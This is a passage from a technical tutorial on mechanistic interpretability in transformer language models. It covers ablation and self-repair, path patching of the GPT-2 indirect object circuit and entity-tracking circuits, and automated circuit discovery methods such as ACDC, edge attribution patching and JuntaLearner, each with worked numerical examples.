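Ablating a head can cause only a small drop even when no backup takes over, because some later components partly cancel what earlier ones wrote. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a later component responds by subtracting 1.4, for a net contribution of 0.6. Removing the head also removes that response, so the logit difference falls by only 0.6.

The formula gives a self-repair of 1.4, the same as if a backup had supplied that amount, but no component has taken over the head's work. The correct measure of what the head added to the output is 0.6, which the direct effect of 2.0 would overstate. One can tell the two cases apart by checking the later component's contribution in the original run, which is small for a backup and already negative for an eraser.

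Elhage and colleagues found early hints that attention heads erase information. Some heads attended mainly to their own position and had an OV matrix with large negative eigenvalues, so they would write roughly the negative of part of what they read. A direct test would subtract an earlier head's output from the suspected eraser's value input and check whether the cancellation stops. Erasure can also be selective. McDougall and colleagues, cited in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is predicting. Removing a head that promotes the token also weakens this suppression.

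McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs similarly erase some of the model's preferred answer. When they removed attention at layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less. When they removed it at earlier layers, other attention layers played a larger role. Rushing and Nanda traced some of the compensation to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons varied between prompts, and for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

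### Why self-repair happens

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components and so favour models that can work without them, but they didn't test this.

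Some self-repair requires no learned response at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and the remaining contributions grow. For a head whose output reaches only the final normalization, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

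Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warned that this figure is only a rough indication. The type of ablation also matters. They examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. The scaling factor fell on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on 91% with resample ablation.

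They also proposed that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the work is complete. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. Consistent with this, Backup Name Mover Heads also move names in ordinary text, and they start doing so in the indirect object task when they receive the residual stream that the regular Name Mover Heads normally read. But Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous-token and induction heads aren't repaired, so the explanation may not cover heads that act as relays.

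Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes this. It argues that backups don't switch on after damage but respond in proportion to the signal all along:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the later component's contribution, $\lambda$ is the dose and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. The invented backup would fit this with a contribution of its own of 1.8 and a slope of −1.8. In the original run ($\lambda = 1$) these cancel, so the backup appears inactive. It contributes 0.9 when the main head's signal is halved, 1.8 when the signal is removed, and 3.6 when it is reversed. A backup that switched on only in an emergency would contribute nothing until the signal fell below some level.

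The experiments tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false statements. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Most of these opposed the main signal, and a minority reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91). In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the rule, and all seven opposed the main signal.

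This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. It is weaker evidence for a single cause of self-repair, because the researchers selected directions whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, and the rule holds only up to a full reversal of the signal. The study attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalization, far below the earlier 30%, but the two figures are based on different components, texts and measures. The dose idea could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since a replacement from unrelated text gives a different dose each time. This is hard to check because ordinary text doesn't come with matched contrast prompts.

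### Freezing the other heads

The most direct remedy is to freeze the backup heads' outputs at their values from the original run, so the backups can't respond. In the example, removing the main head then lowers the logit difference by the full 2.0. It is worth also reporting the result of removing the head without freezing the backups. The frozen run measures what the head contributed in the intact model, while the unfrozen run measures how well the model performs without it.

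A researcher can freeze later heads' attention patterns or their whole outputs. Freezing the patterns stops a backup head from moving its attention to the right token, but its output can still change through its values. Freezing the outputs prevents both changes. However, freezing the output of every later head also removes the indirect route, leaving only the direct effect. To test whether head 8.6 acts as a relay, a researcher would have to let Name Mover Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 respond while freezing the heads outside the proposed route. Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing the normalization factor and avoiding zero ablation.

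Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, saw the benefit of freezing when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Their prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". They broke the residual stream down into features, which are directions associated with recognizable concepts. When they suppressed a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle at the position of "Sally", in the keys of roughly 3–10% of heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

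When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads had been compensating by attending where they otherwise wouldn't, but they left a detailed study for future work. Their result supports freezing as a remedy, but because they altered keys instead of removing heads, they didn't measure how much an ordinary ablation would miss.

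### Removing groups and restoring heads

Another remedy is to remove the head and its backups together. In the invented example, removing the backup alone changes nothing, removing the main head lowers performance by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 2.0. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well after they removed any single MLP except the one in the first layer, but failed when they removed all the later ones together.

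Testing every group of heads quickly becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by first removing a set of heads already known to matter. It then ranks every other head by how much more harm its removal does in this reduced model than in the intact one. In the example, the effect of removing the backup head grows from 0 to 1.8, which puts it near the top.

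On the indirect object task, this ranking identified the known backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.665. Freezing the selected heads after removing the main ones sharply reduced the logit difference, which confirms that they had been maintaining it. The method needs a good starting set and can't reveal backups for a head that nobody has removed.

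In a restoration test, the researcher runs the contrast prompt, replaces one head's output with its output from the original prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference returns. If two heads carry the same information and either one is enough, removing one has no effect but restoring one recovers the behaviour. If the model needs both heads, the behaviour disappears when either is removed and doesn't return when only one is restored. Running both removal and restoration tests can therefore distinguish backups from heads that work together. A restored head may still look weak if later components erase part of its output.

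### What ablation can establish

A clear drop after ablating a head, larger than in suitable controls, shows that the head matters for the chosen prompts and replacement. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is often enough to find a circuit, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and incomplete self-repair usually leaves some visible effect. A small drop is harder to interpret because the head may be irrelevant, a backup may have taken over its role, or a later component may have been erasing its output.

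Even a large drop in the logit difference after removing head 8.6 doesn't show which later heads the effect runs through. It could run through the queries of 9.9, 9.6 or 10.0, or through a head nobody has examined. The drop also doesn't show whether 8.6 was carrying the position of the earlier "John", the name itself or both, because the ablation removes them together. Blocking 8.6's attention from position 13 to position 9 would confirm where it gets the information, but wouldn't show which head receives that information or what it contains.

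## Testing one route with path patching

Path patching can show which later heads use the output of head 8.6. It changes what 8.6 contributes to one chosen input, such as the query of Name Mover Head 9.9, and leaves its other contributions unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to trace the indirect object circuit.

### Four runs of the model

The experimenter chooses an original prompt, a contrast prompt, a sender, and one input (query, key or value) of a receiver. The test then takes four runs:

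1. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the contrast prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output from the contrast run. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from step 1, but let the MLPs and the normalization respond. Save the receiver's input, which now reflects the change in the sender.
4. Run the original prompt again and replace only the receiver's input with the saved one. Let everything after the receiver respond, then measure the logit difference.

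The change in the logit difference measures the effect of this link. Freezing the heads in step 3 cuts every path from the sender to the receiver that runs through a third head. The remaining paths follow the residual stream, either directly to the receiver or through MLPs. Step 4 freezes nothing, so the change can spread from the receiver to the output through any later head. If the receiver is the final residual vector instead of a head, step 3 gives the sender's direct effect and step 4 is unnecessary.

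Suppose a toy model has only one position and its residual stream is a single number. The sender writes 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrast prompt. An MLP adds half of what it reads, another head then adds a copy of what it reads, and the receiver reads the total. On the original prompt, the receiver reads 4 + 2 + 6 = 12.

| What responds when the sender changes | Receiver's input | Change |
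|---|---|---|
| The MLP and the other head | 3 | −9 |
| The MLP only (path patching) | 7.5 | −4.5 |
| Neither | 9 | −3 |

The residual stream alone accounts for 3 of the 9 units, the path through the MLP for 1.5, and the paths through the other head for 4.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that ordinary patching can't tell apart. Component A may affect the prediction only through B, or it may do so directly while B reads A's output and amplifies or dampens the effect. Replacing A's whole output changes the prediction in both cases, but path patching from A directly to the model's output changes it only in the second.

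### MLPs along the way

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs unfrozen because they were studying how information moves between positions, and only attention heads can move it. A path through an MLP therefore counts as direct. Five MLPs, in layers 3 to 7, lie between Duplicate Token Head 3.0 and S-Inhibition Head 8.6. A path can go through or skip each one, so the "direct" link consists of 2⁵ = 32 paths.

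Unlike composition scores, path patching still detects the link if an MLP converts what 3.0 wrote into another direction before 8.6 reads it. But the result doesn't show that the MLP was involved, and the MLPs matter for this task. Without any MLPs after the first, the mean logit difference was −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name on average.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) instead treats each MLP as a separate component. GPT-2 has to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the contrast prompt, the war starts in 1701, so almost any ending is valid. The researchers could replace MLP 10's direct contribution to the logits with its value from the contrast prompt, without changing what layer 11 receives. They could also restrict the change to the path from layer 10's attention heads through MLP 10 to the logits, which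 isolates the link between those heads and the MLP. This gives a more detailed account but multiplies the number of paths to test.

### Tracing the indirect object circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the output because the heads found at each stage become the receivers for the next stage. They used the three-name contrast prompts and averaged each result over more than 200 prompt pairs.

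Wang and colleagues first patched the path from each head to the logits at the last position. Patching this path for head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching it for 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it. The first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, which suggested that they copy it. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual vector at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and applied the unembedding. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they named these heads Name Mover Heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but passed the same test only with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, so they named these Negative Name Mover Heads.

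Wang and colleagues next asked why the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". They looked only at the heads' queries, because the OV test had already accounted for the values and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. This argument is reasonable but untested, so they could have missed heads that act through those keys.

Wang and colleagues patched the path from each earlier head to the Name Mover Heads' queries and identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". When all four paths were patched at once, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four are called S-Inhibition Heads because their attention patterns show that they read from the repeated subject (S), "John", and the patching shows that their output inhibits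 the Name Mover Heads' attention to that name.

Wang and colleagues tested the queries, keys and values of these four heads. The values mattered most, and no head had a significant effect through the queries. Four other heads, all at the second "John", acted through the values. Their attention patterns separate them into two groups, which patching alone would not have done. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it. In the same test on the keys, heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 had weaker effects, and their attention patterns were similar but more diffuse.

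The second pair looked like induction heads, which should depend on previous-token heads through their keys. Patching paths to those keys at "went" identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the preceding token. Wang and colleagues also tested the queries at the second "John", which the pointer version of induction would use, and found no significant effect. The K-composition version is therefore better supported in this task.

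Sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, tested the heads outside the task. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token scores in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after it. The weaker head 0.10 failed this test. In ordinary text it attends mostly to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when the token is a repeated name.

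Wang and colleagues listed some checks they did not have time to run, such as examining whether the Duplicate Token Heads' weights copy position information. Their patching is stronger evidence for the links between groups of heads than for the account of how each early head works.

### The same search in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the search in a larger model, GPT-2 Medium. They found the same kinds of heads, but the most important head for the logit difference was a negative mover head, 19.1, which attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers its logit.

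They then traced a second task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one. The route again started with duplicate-token and induction heads, and the mover heads were largely the same. In the middle of the route, however, the mover heads' queries depended on three "content gatherer" heads instead of inhibition heads. Content gatherer heads collect information about the object in the question. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were shared.

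The model got only 49.6% of these colour questions right. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads, along with head 19.1, to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, or to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours. This is good evidence for the link from inhibition heads to mover heads, because the intervention had the predicted effect in a task other than the one where the researchers first traced the link.

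### Testing any set of paths

Wang and colleagues' procedure tests one link at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized it to test claims about any set of paths from the input to the output. Several later components usually read the same earlier component's output, so changing that output for one changes it for all. To avoid this, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each later component its own copy of the earlier one, and continue copying backwards until every path has its own copy of the input.

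For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ that each add to the residual stream, the model computes

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

After copying, this becomes a function with four separate inputs, one for each path:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the claim that the path through both layers is unimportant, we give $x_3$ the contrast input and the other three the original. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input and $f_1$ triples its input, with an original input of 1 and a contrast input of 2. The normal output is 12 for the original input and 24 for the contrast input. The mixed run gives 3 × (4 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 18, so the output moves by 6 of a possible 12. The claim is poor because it explains only 50% of the behaviour.

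When a claim has several unimportant paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same contrast prompt for all of them. If each path had its own prompt, three heads that do the same job would supply information from three different prompts, and a later component would receive an average that no single prompt could produce. Using one prompt also means that two paths that cancel each other count as jointly unimportant, even though each has an effect when tested alone.

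### How much the induction pair explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to study induction in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. Attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was the previous-token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. They ran the model on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts and measured how much testing each claim changed the loss on the actual next token. On their scale, a claim scores 0% if it is as inaccurate as claiming that the two induction heads don't matter.

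In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the minimal account makes three claims about an induction head at the second "cat". Its value input depends only on the attended token, "sat". Its query depends only on the current token, "cat". Its key depends only on what head 0.0 wrote at "sat". Tested together, these claims explained just 28.2%. The researchers then added paths in three rounds:

| Paths treated as important | Value | Query | Key | All together |
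|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With the other layer 0 heads reading the same tokens | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With matches of up to three tokens | | | | 55.2% |
| With the attended token in the keys of head 1.5 | | | | 73.5% |

The first round started from the observation that several layer 0 heads attend to their own position. They add a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads may have learned to read alongside the original. Allowing for this improved the value and query claims considerably, but the key claim hardly at all. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the induction heads might be matching sequences of tokens rather than single tokens, and allowing for this improved the result again. Elhage and colleagues had seen signs of the same kind of head in another model, using corrected composition scores.

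In the last round, the researchers looked for individual tokens on which the patched model did worse than the original. Many were repeated names, such as "Newport". They proposed that head 1.5 also promotes words that tend to recur, whatever comes before them. The three-token version's results fit this idea, since it explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps but only 46% on uncommon repeated words in general. Head 1.5 can pick out such words only if its keys contain the words themselves, so the researchers added the paths that carry the words into the keys.

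Adding paths usually raises the score, and treating every path as important gives 100% by definition, so the increase to 73.5% doesn't confirm each addition separately. The low starting score is more informative. The researchers had used attention patterns to find suitable heads and a plausible mechanism, but the simple version of that mechanism left most of the heads' effect unexplained.

A high score doesn't prove that the list of paths is complete. If five identical components decide an answer by majority vote, a list with any three of them scores 100%, although the model uses all five.

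### A rebinding circuit in four models

Later studies have extended the backward search to more stages and larger models. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies how models track objects that change places. In one prompt, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. After an instruction to swap the contents of Boxes R and S, the model has to say what Box R contains.

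A model could update its record of both boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or it could leave the original record alone and work out which box to look up when the question arrives. Oh and Demberg first patched whole residual vectors at different positions and layers. Information about "sock" went directly from its original mention to the final position, while information about the boxes went through several intermediate positions after the swap. Patching at the final position also had a stronger effect than patching at the full stop after the swap instruction. These results favour the second possibility.

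Path patching then supplied the heads. The contrast prompts kept the wording but assigned objects to boxes at random. The search had five stages, starting at the output. At each stage, Oh and Demberg scored every head as a possible sender on 100 prompts by how much patching lowered the probability of the right answer. They kept the 50 highest-scoring heads in each of the first two stages, then 25, 10 and 10. Finally, they pruned heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy. The roles are adapted from an earlier account of object tracking without swaps, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). These are the groups in the order in which information passes through them, with the number of heads left after pruning:

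| Group and proposed role | Acts through | Gemma2-9B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: identifies the box | Values of D | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| D: passes on the swap | Queries of C | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| C: updates the position | Values of B | 9 | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| B: points to the object | Queries of A | 17 | 29 | 20 | 25 |
| A: retrieves the object | Output | 11 | 19 | 13 | 8 |

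The last two links have the same form as those in the indirect object circuit, where early heads change the S-Inhibition Heads' values, and the S-Inhibition Heads change the Name Mover Heads' queries.

Group E is empty in two of the four models. Oh and Demberg suggest that other heads may perform its function in those models, or that the information about the box may already be in the residual stream at the position where group D needs it. Pruning removes heads' outputs but leaves the rest of the stream in place, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The evidence for a five-group chain is limited to Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B, and in Llama3.1-8B it depends on a single head, 5.21.

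To test the circuits, Oh and Demberg replaced all other heads' outputs with averages and ran 300 new examples. With three objects to choose from, chance is 0.33. The margin is the logit of the right object minus that of its competitors:

| Measure | Gemma2-9B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heads in the circuit | 5.7% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy of the full model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
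| Accuracy of the circuit | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy of random heads | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Margin of the full model | 8.87 | 17.83 | 0.84 | 4.72 |
| Margin of the circuit | 2.76 | 14.10 | 2.32 | 3.70 |

The circuit in Gemma2-9B keeps 89% of the full model's accuracy but only 31% of its margin, so accuracy alone overstates how well the circuit reproduces the model. In Llama3.2-3B, the circuit has a larger margin than the full model, so the removed heads, on balance, pushed the output away from the right answer.

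Separate evidence supports Group B's role in choosing the position. Oh and Demberg copied the group's attention patterns from a contrast prompt, in which the answer was in a different position, into the run on the original prompt. In Gemma2-9B, this raised the logit of "rabbit", the object at that position in the original prompt, by 6.79. Copying the patterns from a prompt with different objects in the same positions raised the logit of the new object by only 0.26. The group was similarly important in the other models, except Llama3.2-3B.

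They also estimated directions in group B's queries and keys that represent which box–object pair to look for. In Gemma2-9B, shifting the queries moved attention to the other pair and raised its object's logit relative to the original by 4.25, compared with 0.48 for a random shift. Shifting the queries and keys together left attention almost unchanged, which is expected if the head matches queries against keys. In the Llama models, shifting the queries changed the answer no more than a random shift did, and most of the effect came from the keys. So the models may have the same chain of groups but use different mechanisms within each group.

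The table describes links between groups, not verified routes through individual heads. In Gemma3-12B, for example, group A includes head 4.1, but 26 of the 29 heads in group B can't affect that head because they are in later layers.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) independently found that models gather the relevant information only when the question appears. They used path patching on CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B to compare objects that start in a box with objects put there later. Both cases involved four groups of heads with similar roles. The two circuits shared many heads in the later groups but very few in the earlier ones. Even so, the earliest groups were the most interchangeable when Tang and colleagues patched heads from one circuit into the other. So a route can keep its general form while the heads at its start change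 with the wording of the task.

### Which prompt to patch into

The searches above insert values from the contrast prompt into a run on the original prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether a path is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising inserts original values into a run on the contrast prompt, as in the restoration test for single heads, and tests whether a path is enough to restore the behaviour.

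Noising and denoising require different numbers of paths. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The circuit has three paths: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. A noising test of the whole circuit has to leave all three intact and corrupt everything else. A denoising test needs to restore only the two that start at the words, because the head then passes the right information to the neuron by itself. Restoring the neuron's output alone also brings back "Prize", so a successful denoising test doesn't show that the experimenter has found the earlier parts of the circuit.

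*The Key Handoff* (2026) tests whether selected attention heads are sufficient and necessary for an effect in hybrid language models, which have attention in only some of their layers. The researchers used denoising on one set of examples to choose eight heads in layer 40 of Nemotron-H, then tested those heads on new examples. After a change earlier in the model, they passed on only the resulting changes in these eight heads, and this nearly reproduced the full effect. When they instead held the eight heads fixed and let everything else change, most of the effect disappeared. In a related model, Nemotron-3 Nano, part of the effect remained when they held the selected heads fixed, because a later attention layer provided another route.

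### Contradictory information in the third run

Path patching creates internal states that no real prompt would produce. When head 3.0's output comes from a three-name prompt, it indicates that no name is repeated, while the original outputs of heads 0.1, 5.5 and 6.9 still indicate that "John" is. The S-Inhibition Heads then receive contradictory information, so their response may not reflect how they normally use 3.0's output.

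*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that such states are common across several kinds of intervention, though some are harmless. It also cites a finding that patching results include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted values. Closely matched contrast prompts should therefore give more reliable results.

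Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated the difference by giving GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", with numbers from 0 to 100. Across these prompts, the probability that the model continued with another number was 88.1%. When head 5.6 received the prompt's number with random noise added, the probability fell to 82.5%. When the head received a different number instead, the probability was 88.0%. Head 5.6 may help the model recognize that the token is a number, information that noise destroys but a different number preserves. An experimenter who used only noise could wrongly conclude that the head carries the number's value.

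### What a step-by-step search misses

A backward search scores one sender at a time, so it can miss heads that matter only together. For example, two senders might each add 3 to a receiver's attention score for "Mary", where the receiver would otherwise attend equally to four positions. Patching either sender alone lowers the weight on "Mary" only from 0.99 to 0.87, but patching both lowers it to 0.25. A search that keeps only heads with a drop of at least 0.2 would discard both. Backup heads cause a similar problem in the fourth run, where their outputs can change in response to the patch.

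Errors also accumulate across stages. If the first stage misses a receiver, later stages won't look for the heads that supply it. A fixed quota, such as Oh and Demberg's 50 heads, reduces this risk but lets in heads that contribute almost nothing, which become receivers in the next stage. Pruning can remove these heads afterwards but can't recover heads the search missed. Patching a whole group at once, as Wang and colleagues did with the S-Inhibition Heads, at least tests the joint effect of the heads already identified.

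The search runs in stages to save time. The five-stage search took about 16 hours for Gemma3-12B on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. With 768 heads, five stages require at most 3,840 scores. The model has 866,304 possible links from one head to another's query, key or value, and testing them all at the same speed would take about five months.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the computation differently, by first selecting a set of important heads and then testing every pair within it. For 50 heads, this means at most 1,225 pairs. But a relay head left out of the initial selection can't appear in the result. The method as described also doesn't freeze the heads between the two being tested, so a high score may come from a route through a third head. Gradient-based approximations are much faster than either approach, and researchers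 can use them to choose which links to test with four full runs.

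## Mapping routes automatically on a given prompt

Path patching tests one link at a time, and a backward search follows only the heads found at the previous stage. Automated methods cover the whole model. Some repeat the patching experiment for every connection, some estimate the results from gradients, and others calculate, without patching, which earlier heads produced a given attention score.

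### Removing connections one by one

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a 2023 method, is the most direct automation of patching. As *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes it, ACDC starts with every connection in the model and tries removing each one. If the task measure stays within a set tolerance of its original value, the connection is left out. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

Testing each connection takes at least one run of the model. In GPT-2 small, the connections between heads alone require at least 28,512 runs per prompt pair.

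The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests links. Suppose heads 7.9 and 8.6 send the same information to head 9.9, which needs only one copy. Removing the link from 7.9 changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. The link from 8.6 is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested the links in the opposite order, it would keep the one from 7.9 instead. A link's absence from an ACDC circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

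### Estimating every connection from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces most of these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the logit difference $Y$ gives the rate at which $Y$ changes when a receiver's input changes slightly. Multiplying it by the change in the sender's output predicts the effect of patching that link:

$$\text{score}(\text{sender} \to \text{receiver}) = (z' - z)^T\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_{\text{receiver}}}$$

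Here $z$ and $z'$ are the sender's outputs on the original and contrast prompts, and $x_{\text{receiver}}$ is the input to the receiver's query, key or value weights. If the sender's output changes by (−2, 1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.4, 3), the predicted change in the logit difference is −1.0 − 0.4 + 0 = −1.4.

One run on each prompt gives the output changes for all senders, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all receivers. Scoring each link then takes only a dot product. Keeping a separate score for each token position, rather than adding the scores up, also shows which positions a route passes through.

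### When the softmax is saturated

The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes at a constant rate throughout the replacement. This assumption fails where the softmax is nearly flat, as when a head already puts almost all its attention on one position.

Suppose head 9.9 divides its attention among four positions. On the original prompt, a sender raises the score for "Mary" to 6 while the other three scores are 0, so "Mary" gets 0.99 of the attention. On the contrast prompt, the sender adds nothing and "Mary" gets 0.25, a change of −0.74. But the slope of the attention at a score of 6 is only 0.0073, so the gradient predicts a change of −6 × 0.0073 = −0.04.

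EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes interpolating between the prompts' input embeddings, while *CircuitKIT* describes interpolating between activations. Either way, the computation grows with the number of points. The intermediate inputs also don't correspond to real text, since no word is halfway between "John" and "Carol".

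Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion instead. With $\delta$ for the change in an activation, $g$ for the gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

$$g^T\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta$$

One extra backward pass is enough to calculate the second term. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into smaller steps and add up the estimates. Here are the results for the example:

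| Method | Estimated change in attention to "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Gradient on the original prompt | −0.04 |
| With the second-order term, one step | −0.17 |
| With the second-order term, five steps | −0.76 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −0.75 |
| Gradient on the contrast prompt | −1.13 |
| Actual change | −0.74 |

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example, the score is about 3, which correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy. They propose estimating every component from gradients and correcting only those with high scores.

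They found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, rather than from nonlinearity at the patched component. Curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting for local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The multi-step version reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, where they estimated that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

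The correction brings each estimate closer to the result of patching one component by itself, but backup heads can make even an exact measurement of a single head misleading.

### How current versions compare

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs has the best average result on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit discovery, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). But estimating individual effects more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured exact effects in the indirect object circuit, where the Backup Name Mover Heads scored 0.74 and the regular Name Mover Heads 0.14. When they froze later heads to prevent them from compensating, the order reversed, with the regular heads scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

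Nobody knows beforehand which heads to freeze, so the JuntaLearner method learns from many random trials. It gives each head an adjustable score and uses the scores to draw sets of heads. In each trial, it replaces the outputs of a whole set with their contrast values, and it can also freeze a random selection of later heads. It then raises the scores of heads in the sets whose replacement does the most damage. The sets start large, which exposes heads that matter only together, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest.

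Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The heads it selected were more necessary to the task than those selected by EAP or EAP-IG, and removing them harmed other tasks less, relative to the harm to the target task. JuntaLearner did at least as well as exact patching of one head at a time, but it ranks heads rather than connections, so a researcher still has to find out which of the selected heads communicate.

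Choosing between the circuits these methods produce is a separate problem. Circuits are usually judged by how closely they reproduce the model's output. In one set of comparisons, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that this measure scored the worse circuit higher in 15.9% of pairs from EAP and 24.4% of pairs from EAP-IG.

### Tracing without a contrast prompt

Ferrando and Voita (2024) proposed information flow routes, a method that needs only one run on one prompt. It starts at the prediction and works backwards, keeping the components that contribute most to the vector at each step. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) lists three advantages of single-run tracing: it is much faster than patching, it doesn't depend on the choice of contrast prompt, and it can't trigger self-repair because nothing is removed.

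The disadvantage of using a single run is that there is no contrast to subtract, so heads that promote names in general also appear in the trace. Too many other heads may also look relevant because, as Franco and Crovella point out, most earlier heads write at least something into the directions that any later head reads for its query or key.

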